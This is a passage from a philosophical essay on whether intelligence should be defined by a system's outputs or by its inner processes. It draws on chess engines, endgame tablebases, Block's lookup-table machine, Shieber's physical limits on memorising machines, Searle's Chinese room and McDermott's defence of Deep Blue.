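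Sritriratanarak and Garcia also argue against leaving the definition to psychologists and philosophers, who have mostly studied how humans and animals think. Adapting a remark by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, they say that a zoologist's definition of swimming is not much use for studying how submarines move. They want a definition that rules out the complaint "that's not how humans think" from the start. According to Mind Hacks' *dennett on chess and artificial intelligence* (2007), the philosopher Daniel Dennett similarly argues that if a machine can play chess, its different mechanism is irrelevant to whether it is genuinely playing.

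This argument works well against definitions modelled on people, but it doesn't refute the process view in general. A definition can describe the required process abstractly enough to include Martians and still exclude some ways of getting the right answer. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026), for example, requires the same computation to receive the same value on any physical medium, whether neurons or silicon. But its measure compares the number of independent outputs a system can produce with the length of the system's description. A short program that handles endless new cases scores very highly, while a lookup table, which needs a separate entry for every case, scores close to zero. Block's lookup machine would fail by this standard whether it was made of silicon or brain tissue.

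Defenders of the output view can still point out that any abstract list of acceptable processes comes from the processes people already understand. McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, concedes that researchers "cannot yet characterize in general" which computational procedures they want to call intelligent. If an unfamiliar intelligent procedure appeared, people would probably notice it because of its results.

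### Checking from the outside

Software engineers have two ways to test a program. In black-box testing, the tester supplies inputs and checks the outputs without seeing the code, so knowledge of the design can't bias the choice of tests. In white-box testing, the tester examines the code, typically after the program has failed, to find the cause. Sritriratanarak and Garcia argue that a useful definition of intelligence must allow black-box testing. People who disagree about whether Stockfish understands chess can still agree that it won 59 to 41, so a definition based on the score lets them settle at least one question.

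*On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) also lists among its criteria that observable outputs should be enough to test for intelligence. But it defines intelligence as the ability to generate new examples of a concept from given ones. Someone shown a horse, for instance, might offer a car, because both carry people. A chess match does not test this ability, so requiring observable evidence rules out some definitions without singling out the output view.

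Critics also doubt that public tests measure the right thing. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) argues that benchmarks treated as general measures of progress are narrow products of their time, and that they stand in for the capacity of interest without measuring it. This is a serious objection to inferring general intelligence from a test score. But it assumes what it needs to prove when applied to the claim about chess, because on the output view the capacity of interest is the capacity to play well, which games measure directly.

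A better reply to the argument from public checking is that mechanisms can be public too. Anyone can download Stockfish's source code and confirm that it searches, so its workings are as open to inspection as its match results. The argument is strongest when the mechanism is hidden, as with human brains and AI models whose owners keep them private. Even then, being unable to see a mechanism easily is a reason to use a different test, but it doesn't show that the mechanism is irrelevant. Doctors, for example, diagnosed infections by their symptoms long before they could see the bacteria responsible.

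### The standard after Deep Blue

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a six-game match in May 1997. By the usual description of AI researchers' goal, this should have counted as intelligence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* quotes Marvin Minsky's description of that goal as making machines do things that "would require intelligence if done by men", and playing chess at that level certainly would. Many commentators nevertheless denied that the machine was intelligent, because it searched millions of move sequences "blindly" and understood nothing.

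The computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, a longer version of a *New York Times* article, argues that commentators wrongly assumed that intelligent behaviour has to come from intelligent steps. Any explanation of intelligence must eventually break it down into parts that are not intelligent, or it explains nothing. Each neuron in a grandmaster's brain performs simple operations that show no intelligence on their own, so if unintelligent steps meant that Deep Blue was not intelligent, Kasparov would not be intelligent either.

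McDermott also attacks the comparison with human thought. When people told him that grandmasters do not examine 200 million sequences a second, he asked how they knew. They usually answered that grandmasters are not aware of doing so, but people are unaware of most of what their brains do. He agrees that grandmasters probably don't search as Deep Blue does, and supposes that they instead compare the position with 10,000 others they have studied. Observers would call this insight because the right position "just occurs" to the grandmaster. They would call a computer blind for doing the same thing, because they could see it plod through the 10,000 positions. He concludes that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an airplane flies because its wings don't flap.

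Several people seem to have thought of the flying comparison at the same time. *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI*, an email discussion from 1997, includes a passage describing the computer as less "intelligent" than the stupidest person, and a contributor answers that the Wright brothers' airplane was not much like a bird either. The dispute was still going on ten years later, when the Mind Hacks blogger heard people say that a computer able to beat humans at poker would be a genuine example of artificial intelligence. The blogger suspected that genuine intelligence was "just whatever computers can't do yet".

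The record only partly supports this charge. Some experts questioned the concept before the defeat. *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times report carried in The Spokesman-Review after Kasparov won the first match in 1996, described experts who were already asking what intelligence is. And some observers of the 1997 match became more willing to take the machine seriously. A commentator in the Washington Examiner dismissed the game in which Kasparov confused his move order and Deep Blue used its stored openings to exploit the mistake, but he saw in the second game a "lightning flash" of terrors to come. Deep Blue won both games, and he judged them by how it won, which is irrelevant on the output view.

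McDermott, too, defends the output view only in part. He agrees that Deep Blue "is not actually intelligent", because it is too narrow. It can win a game but can't pick up a piece or talk about the game afterwards. By the end of the article he calls it a "little bit" intelligent. He also draws support from how the machine works, pointing out that chess masters could understand a log of its computations perfectly well. IBM refused to show Kasparov the logs during the match, which McDermott compares to keeping an opponent from bugging the room where a player discusses strategy.

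A critic can have a good reason to stop calling a machine "intelligent" after it succeeds. McCarthy gives an example from IQ testing. A child's ability to repeat a long string of digits correlates well with other mental abilities, so psychologists can learn something about the child from it. Even the simplest computer can repeat millions of digits, but this isn't evidence of its other abilities. Chess may have been a similar sign of intelligence, since people who played it brilliantly were usually good at other things, but Deep Blue played brilliantly without those other abilities. Sritriratanarak and Garcia are sympathetic to the output view, but they don't think that rejecting the Turing test after chatbots passed it counts as moving the goalposts, because the test had assumed that skill at conversation implied intelligence.

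A principled critic, unlike an evasive one, sets a standard that a machine could meet. McCarthy did this for chess. He complained that programs reached grandmaster level by "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding", and he expected that better knowledge of the mechanisms would allow human-level play with far less computation. Stockfish has since gone a long way towards meeting that standard. In the tests of the chess model QUEEN, Stockfish was stronger than a typical grandmaster while searching only 3,000 positions per move, whereas Deep Blue needed about 200 million per second. Much of the computation, however, has moved into training the network. A critic who held McCarthy's view in 1997 should therefore credit today's engines with something that Deep Blue lacked. A critic who finds a new objection after each success has no standard, but that inconsistency does not make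 the output view true.

### Balls, coins and thermostats

Yudkowsky's argument from prediction faces an obvious difficulty. Many mindless processes also have unpredictable steps and predictable ends, so these can't be enough for intelligence. A ball released on a hillside will bounce unpredictably off rocks and finish at the bottom. Nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin, but after 10,000 tosses the share of heads will be between 49% and 51% about 95% of the time.

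Anyone who knows the chances on each coin toss can work out the chances for the total, and supposing that the coins are aiming for half heads adds nothing. With Kasparov, an observer who doesn't know the chances of each move can still predict that he will win from knowing what he is trying to do. The coins also don't correct for interference. If someone replaces them with coins that land heads 60% of the time, the share of heads drifts to 60% and stays there.

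Interference is also the best test for the ball. If someone digs a hole halfway down the hill, the ball will stop in it, because it cannot climb a little now in order to descend a long way later. If someone blocks the road to the airport, the friend will take another one. In a chapter called *Difference-Engines*, Minsky writes that people expect anything with a goal, among other things, to seem to remove obstacles that divert it, go around them or turn them to advantage. Yudkowsky thinks talk of goals is useful when people can disturb a system in ways that make their predictions of its steps wrong, but not their prediction of a narrow final result. In chess, the opponent causes this kind of disturbance on every other move by trying to prevent the win.

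A subtler problem is how to identify the goal. Thirty coin tosses will produce some particular string of heads and tails. Someone could insist that a hidden mind wanted precisely that string, and so hit a target of about one in a billion and deserves 30 bits. Yudkowsky answers that we should posit a goal only if doing so shortens the whole description of events. Stating the supposed goal of the coin tosses means writing out all 30 results, so it saves nothing. By contrast, "Both players want to give checkmate" is very short and helps predict the course of millions of games.

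Thermostats are harder to dismiss than balls or coins, because they do correct for interference. McCarthy defines intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training computers by reward, likes this definition but saw that it depends on knowing what has a goal. Matuschak, in *Rich Sutton*, summarises Sutton's 2016 essay on the question, which borrows from Dennett to argue that having a goal is partly a matter of how an observer can best understand the system. On this view, a goal-seeking system is one that is more usefully understood by its outcomes than by its mechanisms. It is useful for a resident to think of a thermostat as wanting to keep the room at 20 degrees, while a technician repairing it does better to think about switches and wires.

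The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, sets the stricter condition that describing behavior by its goal must reveal a unity that the mechanical description misses. An animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and a physiologist might find nothing that these movements have in common and other movements lack. Describing them all as food-seeking shows what unites them. A thermostat has one mechanism that closes one switch, so the mechanical description already covers everything it does. By Bennett's condition, Stockfish has a much stronger claim to a goal than a thermostat, because a sacrifice, a retreat and a quiet pawn move have little in common on the board except that each helps it win.

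On Sutton's answer, an observer who could follow every step of Stockfish's calculation would have no use for the idea that it wants to win, and Yudkowsky accepts that a powerful enough mind could view human beings in the same way. This is a problem for a definition of intelligence built on goals, because it would be strange if Kasparov became less intelligent whenever someone understood his brain better. Sutton also treats goals as essential. In an interview that Moontower's *what is intelligence?* reproduces, he says that a system without them is just "a behaving system", and he denies that predicting the next word gives a language model a goal. Yet anyone playing chess against such a model would be wise to assume that it is trying to win, which by his own test is a reason to say that it has a goal, at least during the game.

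The output view can avoid all this by taking its standard of success from the rules of chess, without attributing goals to the engine. But a thermostat then qualifies as intelligent too. Keeping a room at 20 degrees is a task with a clear criterion of success, and a good thermostat does it better than a person lighting fires by hand. A defender can accept that the thermostat is more intelligent at that one trivial task. This sounds absurd if "intelligent" implies something about a mind, as "honest" does, but not if it only describes what a system can do, as "strong" does. McCarthy's own phrase suggests a third option, which is to count only the "computational part" of the ability. That excludes the boiler that heats the room, just as it excludes the village idiot's bank account, but separating out the computational part requires some knowledge of how the system works.

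### Whether "intelligent" explains anything

Suppose someone asks why Stockfish won and is told that it is very intelligent at chess. *The Futility of Intelligence*, an online parody of Yudkowsky's own attacks on empty explanations, suggests replacing the word "intelligence" with "magic" and checking whether any information is lost. The claim that an AI will take over the world through superior intelligence seems to convey no more than the claim that it will do so through superior magic, since neither explains how.

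One reader replied by comparing "intelligent" with "fast". Saying that a cheetah won a race because it was fast is informative, since it might have won with a head start or against opponents who weren't trying. Likewise, saying that General Lee won battles because he was intelligent rules out larger armies, better weapons and luck as the explanation. Both explanations leave room for deeper ones. A biologist could explain the cheetah's speed by its muscles, but the first explanation would still be true and informative.

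Another participant pointed out that ruling out luck takes more evidence than it might seem. One average general in sixteen would win four even battles in a row by chance alone. If a brilliant general always wins, and a given general is equally likely beforehand to be brilliant or average, four victories raise the probability that he is brilliant to 94%. If only one general in a hundred is brilliant, the same victories raise it to just 14%. Luck is much easier to exclude in chess than in war, because engines can play hundreds of games under equal conditions and generals cannot fight hundreds of battles that way.

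The objection is sharper against the output view. If being intelligent at chess consists in winning, then "it won because it is intelligent" seems to mean that it won because it wins. It helps to treat intelligence as a lasting capacity rather than judge it by single results. Saying that a glass broke because it was fragile attributes the break to a lasting tendency and rules out that someone hit an ordinary glass with a hammer. Similarly, Stockfish's average result over many opponents can explain one victory by showing that the opponent wasn't ill or careless, and it also predicts the next victory.

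A definition based on average results cannot explain those results. Stockfish wins so regularly because of its search, pruning and neural network, none of which appears in the definition. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) objects that definitions of intelligence rarely describe how intelligence produces intelligent behaviour. It asks how the general factor behind IQ scores would help someone survive on a desert island. A defender of the output view can answer that explaining the engine's success is a job for computer science. The definition only has to identify what needs explaining, just as "fast" describes a cheetah without explaining its speed. Critics who hold the process view think "intelligence" was always supposed to name the cause of such success.

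## The case that the inner process matters

The best-known argument for the process view is a thought experiment that Block published in 1981. He describes a machine that could talk sensibly about anything for an hour, and he argues that it would have no intelligence at all. If he is right, a definition of intelligence that ignores how a system works is wrong.

### A machine that looks up its replies

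Block infers that the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite, because a person can type only so much in an hour and English has a finite number of words. He calls a conversation a "sensible string" if every remark by the second speaker makes sense as a reply. His standard is broad, so nonsense counts as a sensible reply to "Let's see you talk nonsense". A large team with enough time and money could in principle list every sensible string. To keep the answers consistent, Block suggests, the team might write what one particular person would say, such as his Aunt Bertha.

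The machine stores this list and only looks up replies in it. When a judge types a sentence, A, the machine finds all the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types that string's second sentence, B. The judge answers with C. The machine then picks a string that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence. A more compact version stores a branching tree, with one prepared reply to each thing the judge might say at each point.

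This machine can reply sensibly to anything anyone types within the hour, so it meets even the refined definition of conversational intelligence as a capacity. Yet Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". Any wit in its conversation, such as a good pun, comes from the people who wrote the list.

Shieber's *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (2006) quotes a 1956 remark by Claude Shannon and John McCarthy that a machine with a suitable "dictionary" of responses would satisfy Turing's definition without matching the usual idea of thinking. McCarthy later said that people judge intelligence by what something can do, but he evidently thought a dictionary was an exception.

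If the argument is sound, no capacity for good output, however broad, is enough for intelligence. The argument needs only two premises, that the machine has the capacity and that it isn't intelligent. Most readers accept the second at once, but Block has no theory of intelligence to support it. He thinks the machine lacks a certain "richness" of information processing, but admits he can't say much about what this richness is. He argues that a counterexample doesn't need a rival theory. If a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, anyone could reject the definition without being able to define life.

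The conclusion is also limited, because it says only that one kind of processing rules out intelligence, and many other kinds could still be good enough. Block imagines Martians who behave like people but whose minds work on quite different principles, and he says it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. His argument doesn't count against Stockfish either, since Stockfish works out its moves by search and evaluation. It challenges the output view only where that view says "whatever mechanism produces them".

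### Jones and the two grandmasters

Block uses a story about chess to answer the obvious objection that people normally judge intelligence by performance, so this argument gives the word "intelligent" a new meaning. A colleague had told him the story was true. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with Black against the first and White against the second, and seems to be a genius. He plays the first grandmaster's opening move against the second, copies the second's reply back to the first, and so on, so the grandmasters are really playing each other. Jones found the method in a comic book and needs no skill at chess. People who learn this stop calling him a genius, so the ordinary concept of intelligence already allows that a performance can mislead.

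The story is awkward for anyone who relies on ratings. Jones's two games are identical, so whenever he loses one he wins the other, and a draw in one means a draw in both. He always takes exactly one point from two games. Suppose his opponents are rated 2800 and 2750. His performance rating, meaning the rating for which the Elo formula predicts the score he actually got, is then 2775:

1 / (1 + 10<sup>25/400</sup>) + 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−25/400</sup>) = 0.464 + 0.536 = 1

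If Jones started with a rating of 1500 and K were 20, he would at first gain almost 20 points from each pair of games. He would keep climbing towards 2775, which would put him among the best players in the world.

Playing different opponents would expose him. Against beginners rated 800 and 900, he would still score one point from two games, a performance rating of 850, whereas a real 2775 player would almost always win both. His results follow the average rating of his opponents, and a statistician could notice this without knowing his method.

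An even simpler rule is to make Jones play one opponent at a time, with no access to any other game, so that he has nobody to copy. The output view can adopt this rule without looking inside Jones's head, because it only restricts what information reaches him during play. Tournaments already enforce it. The output view should also credit the right player. The grandmaster rated 2800 does face moves of 2750 quality, but they are the other grandmaster's moves, and Jones would have none like them to offer without access to the other game. Shieber notes that the Turing test has the same weakness. A machine that can't hold a conversation could pass by acting as the judge in a second test at the same time and relaying remarks between the two.

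Isolating the lookup machine doesn't stop it from giving sensible replies. Block compares it with a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies that someone else thought of. Cutting off the radio's signal stops the replies, because the person at the other end has to hear each question before answering. The people who wrote the machine's list finished their work before the test began, so there is no signal to cut off. The one-opponent rule therefore defends the output view against Jones but not against the main counterexample.

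### Perfect chess by lookup

Chess endgame tablebases are real lookup tables. Programs build them backwards from a list of every checkmate. They first find the positions where a player can move straight into one of those checkmates, then the positions where every move the defender has leads to one of those positions, and so on, one step further from mate each time. Any position this process never reaches is a draw. A capture leads to a position with one piece fewer, so programs have to build the tables with fewer pieces first.

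Complete tables stop at seven pieces, counting the kings. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man finished the first free seven-piece set in 2018 after five months' work, as revoof, in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, announced on Lichess. Each extra piece multiplies the number of positions by about a hundred:

| Pieces | Positions | Size of the table |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26 billion | 1 GB |
| 6 | 3.8 trillion | 160 GB |
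| 7 | 424 trillion | 18.4 TB |
| 8 | 38,000 trillion | 1.5 to 2 million GB (estimate) |

The estimate for eight pieces comes from *disk-based 8-piece TB generator* by de Man, who posts as syzygy. His 2026 program could in principle produce the full set on ordinary hardware, but he doesn't expect anyone to finish before the end of 2030. A partial set is already available. Lichess' *Op1* describes 63 tebibytes of tables for eight-piece positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote without a capture, which greatly reduces the number of other tables the calculation needs. These positions make up 1.3% of all legal eight-piece positions, but about half of those players reach.

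The tables contain chess that nobody understood beforehand. In one seven-piece position, White needs 517 moves to force a winning capture. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, a single move, a bishop retreat to the corner, would have saved Black. Analysts took about thirty years to show this convincingly, and the new eight-piece tables give the answer at once.

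On the output view, the seven-piece table is more intelligent at these endings than any grandmaster, and nothing could surpass it. Many people find this hard to accept. In 2014 a reader of a philosophy website asked whether a computer that played from a complete solution of chess would be intelligent. The reader's intuition was that it would not, though this seemed to mean that imperfect play could show more intelligence than perfect play. Heck and Rapaport (2014) both replied. Heck thought it quite clear that a program that simply made the best move at each stage would involve no intelligence. Rapaport objected mainly that an agent that could only play chess would not be generally intelligent, and added that some people would consider the method irrelevant if the play was good enough.

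The disagreement is easier to see in a simple game like tic-tac-toe, which has so few positions that a child could memorise the right reply to each. A second child might work out the replies by thinking ahead. The two children would get the same results against every opponent, but a teacher would still want to know which one had memorised the answers, and would probably call the other one cleverer. The teacher has good practical reasons for asking, since the child who thinks ahead is likely to do better at the next game. If only tic-tac-toe matters, it is much less obvious that either child is more intelligent at it.

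Tablebases also show that the complaint about borrowed intelligence can't be the whole objection. The conversation machine's wit belongs to its authors, but nobody thought of the 517-move win. The program that found it works through positions mechanically and has no more insight into chess than a program that sorts names. Block allows for this in a footnote, where he says that a lookup machine that arose by cosmic accident, with no authors, would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would still be of the most elementary sort. His case against the table therefore has to rest on the simplicity of its processing, so it depends on the richness he could not define.

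A defender of the output view can use "intelligent" in a purely comparative sense. Calling the table the most intelligent player of these endings then means that it is the strongest, without implying that it thinks. But in this sense "intelligent" adds nothing to "strong". Anyone who wants the word to imply more has to accept either that the table has that further quality or that the mechanism matters.

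### Skill copied from another engine

Most real cases lie somewhere between Jones and a player who learned everything alone. Stockfish's developers trained the network in version 19 on positions scored by a network from a rival engine, Leela, adjusting it until its evaluations came close to Leela's. QUEEN, the hybrid chess model, also draws its chess from an existing engine. A critic could say that both, like Jones, echo another player's chess.

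The comparison fails on the most important point, because Jones needs a grandmaster at the other board for every move, while Stockfish plays without Leela's help. Stockfish can't be recalling Leela's evaluations either. Shannon estimated that chess has about 10<sup>43</sup> possible positions, and even a trillion training positions would be a tiny fraction of them. Once a game leaves familiar openings, nearly every position is one Leela never scored for it. Stockfish also wins the championships that Leela enters, so it has surpassed its teacher. Some of that advantage comes from its search, which it did not get from Leela.

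Block would probably agree. He answers the objection that every machine's intelligence is merely its programmers' by saying that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and problem solving would have intelligence of its own, just as people do even though they owe much of theirs to their parents. On his principle, a performance is misleading to the extent that it merely echoes someone else's intelligence.

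Applying that principle to a real game is difficult. Stockfish can consult endgame tablebases during its search, so a single move may combine search, an evaluation learned from Leela and a looked-up result. A grandmaster may play the first twenty moves from preparation that an engine worked out at home, then rely on remembered positions for later moves. Anyone who holds the process view would have to separate these contributions before judging how intelligently either of them played. Someone who holds the output view needs only the result, which is a practical advantage but proves nothing about what intelligence is.

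The grandmaster's memory raises the harder question of whether people would turn out to be unintelligent if psychologists discovered that they do everything by looking up stored responses. Block isn't sure. He considers the possibility that "intelligence" refers to whatever goes on in human heads, in which case he would have to admit that the lookup machine was intelligent. He compares the question to asking an atheist, "What if you turned out to be God?" The atheist can grant that God would then exist and remain an atheist. This reply is consistent, but it makes his verdict on the machine depend on a fact about human brains. Many people would go on calling Kasparov intelligent whatever the psychologists found, and they might take this to show that they had meant his results all along.

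### A table too large to exist

The most natural reply to the lookup machine is that nobody could build it. Block himself estimates that there are about 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical English sentences of twenty words, and he supposes that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences, there are (10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>1500</sup>, possible strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

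The computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculated how long a conversation such a machine could sustain. Someone speaking at 200 words a minute, with about five bits of information per word, produces almost 17 bits a second. Each extra second therefore multiplies the number of entries in the table by about 100,000. In 2006, Shieber took an estimate from physics of how much information the universe can hold, 10<sup>120</sup> bits, and generously raised it to 10<sup>200</sup>. A table that size would still cover only about 140 words, which is less than a minute of speech.

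Shieber later tightened the limit in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) by adding that the machine has to fetch each answer in time, and no signal can travel faster than light. He starts with a machine as large as the universe that stores one bit in every Planck volume, a unit vastly smaller than a proton. Its table would cover 37 seconds of conversation, and making the universe ten times wider would add only 0.6 seconds. Allowing for the time that signals need to cross the machine cuts the limit to 27 seconds, and a stricter bound on storage, based on the surface area of a region, cuts it to 18. A machine with a radius of one mile and a more realistic storage density, a terabit per cubic centimetre, would last 5.6 seconds. In a 2015 blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, Shieber concludes that such machines could pass a test of only a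 few seconds at most, "which is no Turing Test at all".

Block has two answers. The more fanciful is that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, so that a table of any size could fit inside a head. The more important is that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. Shieber accepts the second answer and grants that passing the test does not logically guarantee intelligence. His calculations strongly support the test as evidence of intelligence, but they can't support it as a definition.

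The physical reply is much weaker for chess. The best chess move depends almost entirely on the current position, so a chess table needs only one entry per position, whereas a conversation table needs one for every possible history because a sensible remark depends on everything said so far. The seven-piece table takes up about 0.35 bits per position. If the same compression worked for all 10<sup>43</sup> positions, and a builder could store a terabit in each cubic centimetre, a complete chess table would fill about 3,000 times the volume of the Earth. Even with fifty times as many positions, it would be smaller than the Sun. Light could cross the smaller version in under a second, so the table could answer well within the time limit of an ordinary game. Nobody will ever build one, but its size alone breaks no law of physics, so a defender of the output view cannot dismiss it as physically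 impossible.

### Putting a limit on memory

Another reply changes the definition so that the table no longer qualifies. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote that the task of intelligence is to avert the constant threat of an exponential explosion of search. Responding to an early version of Block's paper, the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed adding this condition to the definition, so that a system would be intelligent if it could respond sensibly while avoiding the explosion.

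Block replies that this concedes his point, because the new condition concerns what happens inside the system, and anyone who adopts it has accepted the process view. He also thinks the condition fails on both of its possible readings. If a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, a sufficiently ingenious lookup machine might qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, since human thinking may also become unmanageable when a task is long enough. Chess engines raise the same problem. Stockfish prunes its search heavily, but the work still grows exponentially as it looks further ahead, so it only postpones the explosion and, by the stricter standard, would be no more intelligent than a tablebase.

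Shieber offers a more exact condition. He objects to the lookup machine because its storage grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, so he prohibits such growth. He argues that this condition is not arbitrary, because it states precisely what people mean when they object that a machine has merely memorised its answers. He also argues that outputs can show whether a machine meets it. If a machine could handle fewer than half of all possible conversations of a given length, the chance that it would handle more than three-quarters of a random sample of 1,000 would be about one in 10<sup>27</sup>. A machine that does this well can therefore almost certainly handle at least half of all such conversations. If the conversations last a minute or more, no machine in the universe could store that many, so the machine that passes must be doing something other than lookup.

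The same reasoning applies to an ordinary chess engine. Stockfish fits on a phone and plays well from almost any position a tester sets up. Its file is far too small to store a move for each of these positions, so the tester can infer, without reading the code, that Stockfish calculates its moves.

The computer scientist David Dowe and the philosopher Alan Hájek proposed a related requirement in the 1990s. According to *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013), they ask that a program be of reasonable size, so that it must compress information about the world. Block's paper predates their proposal, but his reply to Dennett would apply here too, because compression is also a fact about the inside of a system. Compression alone is not a reliable sign of intelligence. A plain list of wins, draws and losses would need about 1.6 bits per position.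 The seven-piece tablebase is less than a quarter of that size, but nobody supposes that de Man's better compression made it more intelligent.

A limit on memory need not be a concession to the process view. The output view already ranks systems relative to a limit on time and hardware, and a chess clock doesn't prescribe how players should think. A storage limit can be the same kind of rule. Organisers could allow each entrant one gigabyte to use however it liked, which would exclude a complete chess table without making the definition depend on mechanisms. This defence is only partial, because if organisers allowed unlimited storage, the table would count as the most intelligent entrant on the output view, whereas Block claims that it isn't intelligent under any rules.

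Block also describes machines that a storage limit would not exclude. One of them stores the position and velocity of every particle in a person's body and calculates how they will move, including those in the typing fingers. It would answer as that person would, and could continue for years by solving the same equations repeatedly. Block believes it would only be computing the paths of particles, even while it seemed to be doing philosophy, but he admits his argument for this is incomplete. A chess version seems to favour the other side. A computer that simulated Magnus Carlsen in this way would play as well as Carlsen, and for the same reasons, since the simulated brain would go through the same steps. Most people who would hesitate to call it conscious would much more readily call it brilliant at chess.

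### The man in the room

To support his intuition about such simulations, Block replaces the robot's computer with a tiny man who knows only Chinese and has a manual, also in Chinese, that describes how somebody's mind works. When a visitor asks for that person's favourite philosopher, the man uses the manual to work out which noise the person would make, and the robot says "Heraclitus", though the man understands neither the question nor the answer.

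The philosopher John Searle later adapted his famous Chinese room example to chess. A man who does not know how to play chess sits in a locked room. People outside pass in symbols that stand for positions on a chessboard, though he doesn't know this. He follows a rule book and passes out other symbols, which stand for winning moves. Observers conclude that he is a good player. Searle says they are completely mistaken, because the man understands nothing about chess and is doing just what a computer does.

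Searle's objection covers far more systems than Block's. It would apply equally whether the rule book contained a tablebase or the whole of Stockfish, with its search and its network. Block thinks that some systems with a little man inside who shuffles symbols would be intelligent, and that others would not be, because the causal relations among their states don't match those among a person's mental states.

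The easiest answer to the chess room is that it tests only the man, when the moves come from the man and the book together. Without the book, he would lose to any club player, so he has no skill at chess on any view, but together they play well. McDermott calls the underlying mistake misplaced anthropomorphism, which means imagining a person doing the job of one part of a computer and then assuming that the computer must lack whatever that person would lack. He gives another example from David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson's textbook on the philosophy of mind, where they compare the lookup machine to a person who can find square roots only by looking them up in a table, and so doesn't fully understand what a square root is. McDermott replies that the comparison fails because there is nobody inside the machine consulting a table.

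That answer doesn't show that the room understands chess, and a critic can still ask where in the room the understanding is supposed to be. But under the output view, the room as a whole is as intelligent at chess as its results show, whether or not it understands the game. In Searle's story, those results are excellent.

### The table as an optimised mind

McDermott, who had defended Deep Blue in 1997, also argues that nobody is entitled to assume the lookup machine is unintelligent, though almost everyone does.

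McDermott first rules out some easy versions of the machine. Block had suggested that programmers might shrink the table with tricks, such as restricting the conversation to 850 words of Basic English or having the machine ramble as bored people do. McDermott estimates that the tree for an hour's test would have about 10<sup>17,500</sup> branching points, and he says that any technique that could substantially reduce that number would amount to serious AI research. He also rules out a table filled in by actors or writers. It would only play back their thoughts after a delay, and he doesn't see why a long delay should matter more than a short one.

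The remaining possibility is that a program produced the table. Suppose that cognitive scientists write a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind and is as intelligent as she is. It runs in a loop, in which it reads a remark, updates what it believes, replies and waits for the next remark. Programmers sometimes speed up a loop by "unrolling" it, which means writing out its steps repeatedly so that the computer doesn't have to keep returning to the start. An hour-long test can contain only a limited number of remarks, so an automatic procedure could unroll this loop completely. It could then replace the general instructions with separate ones that give the reply to each possible remark by the judge, which would turn the program into the lookup table.

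Every step of this procedure preserves the program's behaviour, and no step requires anyone to think of a reply. McDermott asks at which step the intelligence disappears. He finds no plausible candidate and concludes that the table might be the same mind in a bizarre form that would last only one hour.

The argument has two weak points. First, small changes can add up to a large one even if no single change is decisive, as when a man goes bald one hair at a time. Second, the procedure may itself involve thinking. To find the model's reply to each remark, the computer seems to have to run the model or do something equivalent. If running the model produces thoughts, Aunt Bertha's thinking took place while the table was being built, and the table only plays back the results. The table would then be like the one the actors filled in, which McDermott excluded.

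Tablebases are a real example of this kind of conversion. A program that searched every line to the end of the game would find the same results that a tablebase stores, so the table is that program with its work done in advance. McDermott's reasoning implies that the table has whatever intelligence the search had, which may be very little. The reader who wrote to the philosophy website also asked about a computer that played by examining every possible sequence of moves, and called this strategy "exceedingly 'dumb'". A critic of the output view can accept that converting a program into a table doesn't change how intelligent it is, and still say that neither was ever intelligent.

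McDermott's argument therefore shows that the verdict about the toaster needs a separate argument. It doesn't prove that lookup can be intelligent, and he doesn't claim that it does. A table derived from an intelligent program and a table produced by brute calculation could work in the same way. If only one of them is intelligent, the difference lies in their history, and neither their outputs nor their present inner workings would reveal it.

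### Whether the behaviour gives it away

The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami accepts that the lookup machine is unintelligent, but argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) that the fault lies in its linguistic behaviour, whatever its inner processes are like. If he is right, the example supports a version of behaviourism. He cites Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

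Block considers two ways in which the machine's behaviour would differ from a person's. It can't discuss that morning's news, because its programmers finished the list before the test, and it has nothing to say once the hour is over. He answers that a person can be intelligent without knowing about recent events, as Robinson Crusoe was on his island, and that people can't converse indefinitely either, since they die. A critic might reply that people could go on for ever if they had unlimited memory and never got bored or died. But this reply describes the mental mechanisms behind their conversation, so it brings the inner process back into the definition.

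Neither side wins this exchange outright. Block stipulated that the machine would reply sensibly to anything typed within the hour, so it can fail only outside those limits. A defender of the output view who wants to use such failures has to widen the domain to include them, but Block can then imagine a larger table that covers the wider domain, and the defender can widen it again. The exchange ends only if some finite range of behaviour is enough for intelligence, and Block's table can match any finite range.

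The rules of chess fix every position that can arise, so a complete table of moves would leave no gaps for a tester to find. Its play might still look odd. The existing seven-piece tables, for example, rank winning moves by how quickly they lead to a winning capture, pawn move or checkmate. They may therefore rank taking a rook above a move that leads to mate sooner, though the win is equally certain.

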